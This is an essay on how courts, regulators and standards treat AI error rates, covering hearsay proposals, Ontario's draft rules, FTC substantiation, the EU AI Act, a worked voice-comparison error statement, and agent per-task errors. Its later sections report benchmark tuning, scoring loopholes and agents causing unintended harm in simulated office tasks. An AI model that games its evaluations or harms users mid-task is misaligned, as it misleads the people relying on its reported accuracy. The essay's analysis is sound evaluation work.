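Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the committee chose the wrong approach. His forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that it is true. Courts generally exclude it unless it fits one of many exceptions. Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the culprit. The hearsay rule would normally prevent the officer from testifying that a neighbour had said the same thing.

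The abstract's claim that the federal proposal did not survive public comment is too strong, because the committee revised the text and kept working on it.

Bellin's approach is attractive mainly because it would make AI statements inadmissible by default, so a judge could exclude the officer's testimony without hearing any statistics. The committee had set hearsay aside because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This objection isn't decisive, because some hearsay exceptions apply even when the speaker can't testify, so the law already has ways to decide whether to trust a statement without cross-examination.

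But those exceptions mostly use the circumstances in which a statement was made as a substitute for its accuracy. For example, courts accept routine business records partly because a business depends on them and employees have a duty to get them right. A hospital's AI summaries are also routine and relied upon, yet one in fifty could contain a serious error. Unless the judge used the catch-all exception for especially trustworthy statements, the court might never consider the error rate. Bellin's rule would probably work well against casual chatbot testimony, but less well for specialised tools whose accuracy needs to be measured.

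### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario is preparing rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, describes them based on a summary by Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee that drafted them. If a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court could require it to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and prompts, and the evidence that the system is valid and reliable. The court would presume the evidence inadmissible if the party hid the use of AI. The committee has sent the rules to the province's attorney general, and Lauwers expected revised text in November 2026.

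The attention to prompts fills a gap in the American draft, whose note doesn't mention them. In Lauwers's example, someone could ask an AI to compare an employee's productivity, or her *lack* of productivity, with that of her colleagues. The second wording invites an unfavourable answer. A vendor who measured a 3% error rate with neutral questions hasn't shown the rate for leading ones.

Lawyers can object that prompts reveal their strategy, so the draft doesn't give the other side an automatic right to see them. Lauwers would let a party keep its prompts private, but the judge could then refuse the evidence. That seems fair. The other side could also ask the same system a neutral version of the question and compare the answers, if the party has disclosed which system it used.

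According to Wilbur, the two biases that most concern the committee are sampling bias and unlawful discrimination. Wilbur's account doesn't mention error rates, although evidence of "validity and reliability" would presumably include them. Like Rule 702, the Ontario proposal lets the judge decide what is good enough.

### Evidence behind an advertisement

Courts look at an AI system after someone offers its output in a case, but advertising law applies as soon as a company makes a claim about its product. The FTC has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider adequate. A company therefore needs better evidence to advertise an error rate for drug doses than for film recommendations.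 If the advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, such as a clinical trial, the company must have at least that.

This approach sensibly requires more proof when the stakes are higher, rather than setting one threshold for every case. It also covers how customers would reasonably understand a claim, which matters for a figure like Workado's 98%.

A company can avoid the duty to have evidence for its accuracy claims by leaving accuracy out of its advertising. It can also call its software "highly accurate" and hope that the FTC treats the phrase as harmless boasting. A company that publishes a percentage must have evidence for it but doesn't have to show that evidence to customers. The conditions that Texas imposed on Pieces go further on disclosure to customers, but they bind only that company, for five years.

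### Accuracy figures in the EU

The EU's AI Act takes the opposite approach and will require some companies to state how accurate their "high-risk" systems are. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police evaluate evidence. Article 15 requires each system to have an appropriate level of accuracy for its purpose, and the developer must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs on particular groups of people.

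A buyer could learn from the instructions that the EU's AI Act requires that a face-matching program does badly in dim light. No American rule gives buyers a right to that information. But the Act lets the developer choose the measure, which might be overall accuracy, and it doesn't set a sample size or require a confidence interval. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the developer also checks its own compliance.

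The duty may not apply to many of the products in the earlier examples. General-purpose chatbots aren't high-risk by themselves, and neither is a research tool that a law firm buys. Software that summarises patients' records would normally be high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, and a year later to AI in products that already need safety certification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness.

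An international specification from 2022, ISO/IEC TS 4213, describes how to measure and report the performance of programs that sort cases into categories, such as face-matching programs and AI-text detectors. It is much less useful for programs that write summaries, because testers must first decide what counts as an error.

The table compares these duties with the draft Rule 707 note.

| | Draft Rule 707 note | US advertising law | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
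|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to state an error rate | None, but a party may need one to get its evidence admitted | None | Developer must declare accuracy and the measures used |
| Match between test and use | Judge should consider it | Depends on what the advertisement implies | Developer must describe circumstances that affect accuracy |
| Independent testing | Judge should consider it | Not generally required | Not required for most listed uses |
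| Sample size and margin of error | Not mentioned | Whatever experts would consider adequate | Not specified |
| Treatment of unanswered cases | Not mentioned | Matters if leaving them out misleads customers | Not specified |

The bottom two rows have the weakest requirements. A technical standard could fill both gaps by requiring the full counts, without setting a maximum error rate.

The EU rules could also help courts, since a lawyer could compare the accuracy a developer declared with an expert's testimony. The Act provides for a public database that includes the instructions for many high-risk systems. But the database omits those for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, so a defendant whom the police identified with AI would have to get the declared accuracy from the prosecution.

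## What would a usable error-rate statement look like?

Full counts are useful only with a description of the test that produced them. Suppose a company sells police laboratories a voice-comparison tool. An analyst gives it two recordings, perhaps a ransom call and an interview with a suspect, and the tool returns "match", "no match" or "inconclusive". Here is a complete statement for the tool, with invented figures.

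| Recordings | Speakers | Match | Inconclusive | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Different | 10 | 190 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Clear | Same | 1,760 | 200 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Noisy | Different | 30 | 420 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Noisy | Same | 480 | 430 | 90 | 1,000 |

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use covered | Comparing two phone recordings of adults speaking English, with at least 30 seconds of speech in each |
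| Version | 4.2, with the standard cut-offs |
| Test dates | 2–13 March 2026 |
| Source of recordings | Calls by 9,000 paid volunteers, each in one pair only. Different speakers in a pair have the same sex and regional accent. Noisy calls come from streets, cars and cafés. |
| Operator's role | A trained analyst cuts out other voices and runs the tool but can't change its answer |
| Tester | A university laboratory, for a fixed fee from the vendor, with the right to publish |
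| Failed runs | Included under "inconclusive" |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the false match rate: 0.24% to 0.92% on clear recordings, 2.0% to 4.3% on noisy ones |
| Validity ends | On any change to the model, the cut-offs or the analyst's procedure, and on 31 March 2027 at the latest |

The tool wrongly matched 10 of the 2,000 clear pairs from different speakers, a false match rate of 0.5%. It wrongly matched 30 of the 1,000 noisy pairs, or 3%. It answered "inconclusive" for 420 of those noisy pairs, so the false matches were 5.2% of the 580 it decided. A vendor who pooled all the recordings would get 1.3%, which is too high for clear recordings and too low for noisy ones. A vendor who dropped the noisy recordings and the inconclusive answers could advertise the tool as 98.6% accurate.

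The rule for pairing speakers has a large effect on the false match rate. If the tester had paired them at random, about half the pairs would have been a man and a woman. If the tool never confused a man with a woman, its false match rate on clear recordings would have been about 0.25%, even though the tool was no better. Using each volunteer in only one pair is expensive, but it keeps the results independent, so the usual formula for the intervals applies.

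If the ransom call was noisy, a witness could say, "In tests on noisy calls, the tool reported a match for 480 of 1,000 pairs from the same speaker and 30 of 1,000 pairs from different speakers." A match is therefore 16 times as likely if the suspect made the call as it is if someone else of the same sex and accent made it. For a clear call, the ratio would be 176.

The witness could not subtract the 3% from 100% and say there is a 97% chance that the suspect made this call. If the other evidence put the odds at 100 to 1 against the suspect, a match on a noisy call would raise the chance that the suspect made it to 16 / (16 + 100), or about 14%. An inconclusive answer would hardly change the odds, because this tool gives it about equally often for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. If the caller whispered or spoke Polish, the witness would have no error rate to quote.

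### What do existing formats leave out?

AI developers could put such a statement in the model cards and system cards they already publish. A model card briefly describes a model, and a system card is a longer report that includes safety tests. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them. But *Position* (2026) points out that the test procedure isn't one of the main items in the model card format. It proposes a "Fairness Card" that would make it one, and recommends reporting uncertainty intervals and the result for the worst-performing part of the test.

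STREAM, a checklist for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, comes closer to the voice-comparison statement. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report the number of test items, the exact model version, the scoring method, the uncertainty and the number of runs. They also ask whether anyone compared an automatic grader with other graders, and what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. The checklist has no line for unanswered items or for when the results stop applying. It does include which safeguards were active, so readers can tell that the model may have refused some questions, but not how many.

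Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against this list. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, but seven, such as giving an example question, were met by none. All three reports used the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included.

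The same virology test shows why an error-rate statement should include the format of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to pick all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who saw only the first result would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

Official guidance covers more of the procedure but is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that testers document the intended use of their results, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. In July, nine countries and the EU published *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for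 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends that testers match the conditions of real use as far as practical and check automatic grading against human judgement. But it doesn't cover tests of agents or how to interpret results, so it wouldn't help a witness decide what she may say about them.

Few formats specify when an error rate expires. Williams does in his requirements for testing legal AI, which call for a new evaluation when the tool, the law or the test data change. A legal research tool can become wrong when a court overrules a case, even if its software hasn't changed.

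Developers often leave out even the basic fields. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. Variation of that size can halve an error rate of 4.2%, though it matters little for a score near 90%.

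Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. With 250 items, the two rates would mean about 10 errors and 5, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 5,000 items, they would mean 210 and 100, a difference that chance would be unlikely to produce. The published rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% and then returned to 12.2%, falling and rising when Astra's did, which suggests that OpenAI had changed something about the test.

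OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its test cases are ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and warns that error rates on them are much higher than in ordinary use. This selection also favours new models, because a new model that made just as many mistakes, but on different questions, would look better than the models whose mistakes were used to select the cases.

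*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such gaps are in about 102,000 published results. When the results were grouped by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting an outsider would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, the results came from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the researchers' databases didn't capture, but a buyer would have to find them.

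### When there is no single task

The voice-comparison tool does one thing, whereas people ask a general-purpose assistant to plan holidays, explain contracts and fix spreadsheets. No single error rate could describe all of that. The vendor should instead publish a separate statement for each use it advertises and say that it hasn't tested the rest. A company that sells an assistant "for lawyers", for example, can test it on legal work.

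Suppose a vendor publishes statements for its 20 most common uses, which make up 70% of requests and have an average error rate of 3%. The rate across all requests could be anywhere from 2.1% to 32.1%, because the other 30% have no published rate. Users may also misjudge which statement applies. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from many long ones, which may feel to her like the same job.

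### Errors per action and errors per task

Agents add a further difficulty, because one task may involve dozens of actions. If each step has an error rate of p, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, about 39% of 50-step tasks will contain at least one error.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
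|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that misreads the request may get every later step wrong. Without independence, an average error rate of 1% per step could mean that anywhere from 1% to 50% of 50-step tasks go wrong. The figure is 1% if every step in the failed tasks is an error, and 50% if no task contains more than one. If errors and repairs are all independent and the agent repairs 80% of its errors, the share of tasks that go wrong falls from 39% to about 10%.

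The vendor should therefore count whole tasks. Six clean tasks of 50 steps each contain 300 clean steps, which would support a claim of "below 1% per step" under the 3/n rule if the steps were independent. But six clean tasks are compatible with errors in as many as 39% of tasks. Supporting a claim of "below 1% per task" takes about 300 clean tasks.

The statement should also show whether the same tasks fail each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models in which researchers ran each task five times. Suppose two agents both fail 10% of the time. An agent that always fails on the same tasks will succeed in all five runs on 90% of tasks, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. An agent that is equally likely to fail on any task will succeed in all five runs on only 59% of tasks, and its owner can't predict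 which tasks it will fail.

A wrong file format and a deleted database shouldn't count as the same error either. OpenAI reports several kinds of harm separately in its tests of simulated office work, which it made deliberately difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm 18.8% of the time, and 8.0% when its instructions included rules on when to ask the user for approval. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. An agent's published error rate should therefore include what the agent was told about asking for approval, just as the voice tool's statement describes the analyst's role.

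Counting whole tasks is the right approach, but it takes a lot of work. A tester can collect thousands of similar voice pairs, while two requests to reorganise a company's files may have little in common. Error-rate statements for many agents will therefore be based on a few hundred tasks, so their confidence intervals will be wide and they may not apply well to the next customer's work.

### Can testing keep up with new versions?

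A vendor that updates its model every month doesn't need a new study each time, because most of the work is collecting cases and establishing the right answers. Once the 9,000 volunteers have made their calls, a computer could probably run version 4.3 on the same 6,000 pairs overnight. The new version would get its own statement, and a laboratory that needed a tested tool could stay on 4.2 until that statement was published.

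Tests that involve people can't run overnight, though, so if the analyst could overrule the tool, each major update would need new sessions with analysts. A version number may also be a weak guarantee of stable performance. Williams notes that a model's performance often varies even within a named version, and a laboratory that uses software on the vendor's computers can't see what has changed. The laboratory could rerun a few hundred known pairs each week, which would reveal a large change but probably miss a small one.

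Haste also causes mistakes in testing. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and corrected its scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anyone who used those scores to choose Astra for a clinic in the intervening 19 days relied on the wrong figures. OpenAI recorded the correction in a dated change log, which an error-rate statement should also include.

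### Who pays for the test?

If recruiting and recording each volunteer costs $100, the voice test will cost $900,000 before anyone runs the software. A large company can afford that more easily than a start-up. Courts may increase the pressure to run such tests. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that hearings under the proposed Rule 707 would require error rates and validation studies, and that judges might exclude results from vendors who won't provide them, however accurate the tools are. The same could happen to vendors who can't afford a study.

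The best reply is to share the cost. Ten vendors could use the same recordings for $90,000 each, or a public body could pay. NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A small vendor can also make a narrower claim and test only that. Skipping the test shifts the cost to customers, who then have to discover the errors themselves, often with less money and expertise than the vendor.

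Shared tests will exist mainly for popular uses, however, and a tool for comparing voices in a minority language may never get one. Reporting uncertainty also puts developers with small test samples at a disadvantage. A start-up whose tool makes no false matches in 300 pairs has an upper 95% confidence limit of 1%. A large rival with 10 false matches in 2,000 pairs has a limit of about 0.85%, so the start-up's tool looks worse despite having no observed false matches.

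### Tuning to the published figure

Once buyers compare tools by their false match rates, vendors will work to lower that figure. That helps buyers if the tool gets better at telling voices apart, but the figure can also fall without any improvement on new calls. One form of "benchmaxxing" in the AI industry is rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Forlini reports that OpenAI's announcement of Astra included a disclaimer that scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across all settings for how long the model reasons. The disclaimer is honest, but a customer who uses another setting will get a different error rate.

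Registering the settings in advance and keeping the test cases secret are the best defences, but neither stops a vendor from exploiting loopholes in the scoring rule, which can be closed only after someone notices them. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, for example, because they have more chances to include something that earns points. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points on the professional version of the test for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7.

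Vendors can also tune their tools to the kind of case without seeing the cases. If every statement uses noisy calls from streets, cars and cafés, a vendor can train on thousands of recordings from such places and do no better on a call from a prison corridor. The tester could add new kinds of noise each year, after the vendors have submitted their tools. But then a lower false match rate than last year's might only mean that this year's noise was easier. The tester would therefore also have to keep some of the old conditions, which vendors have had time to learn.
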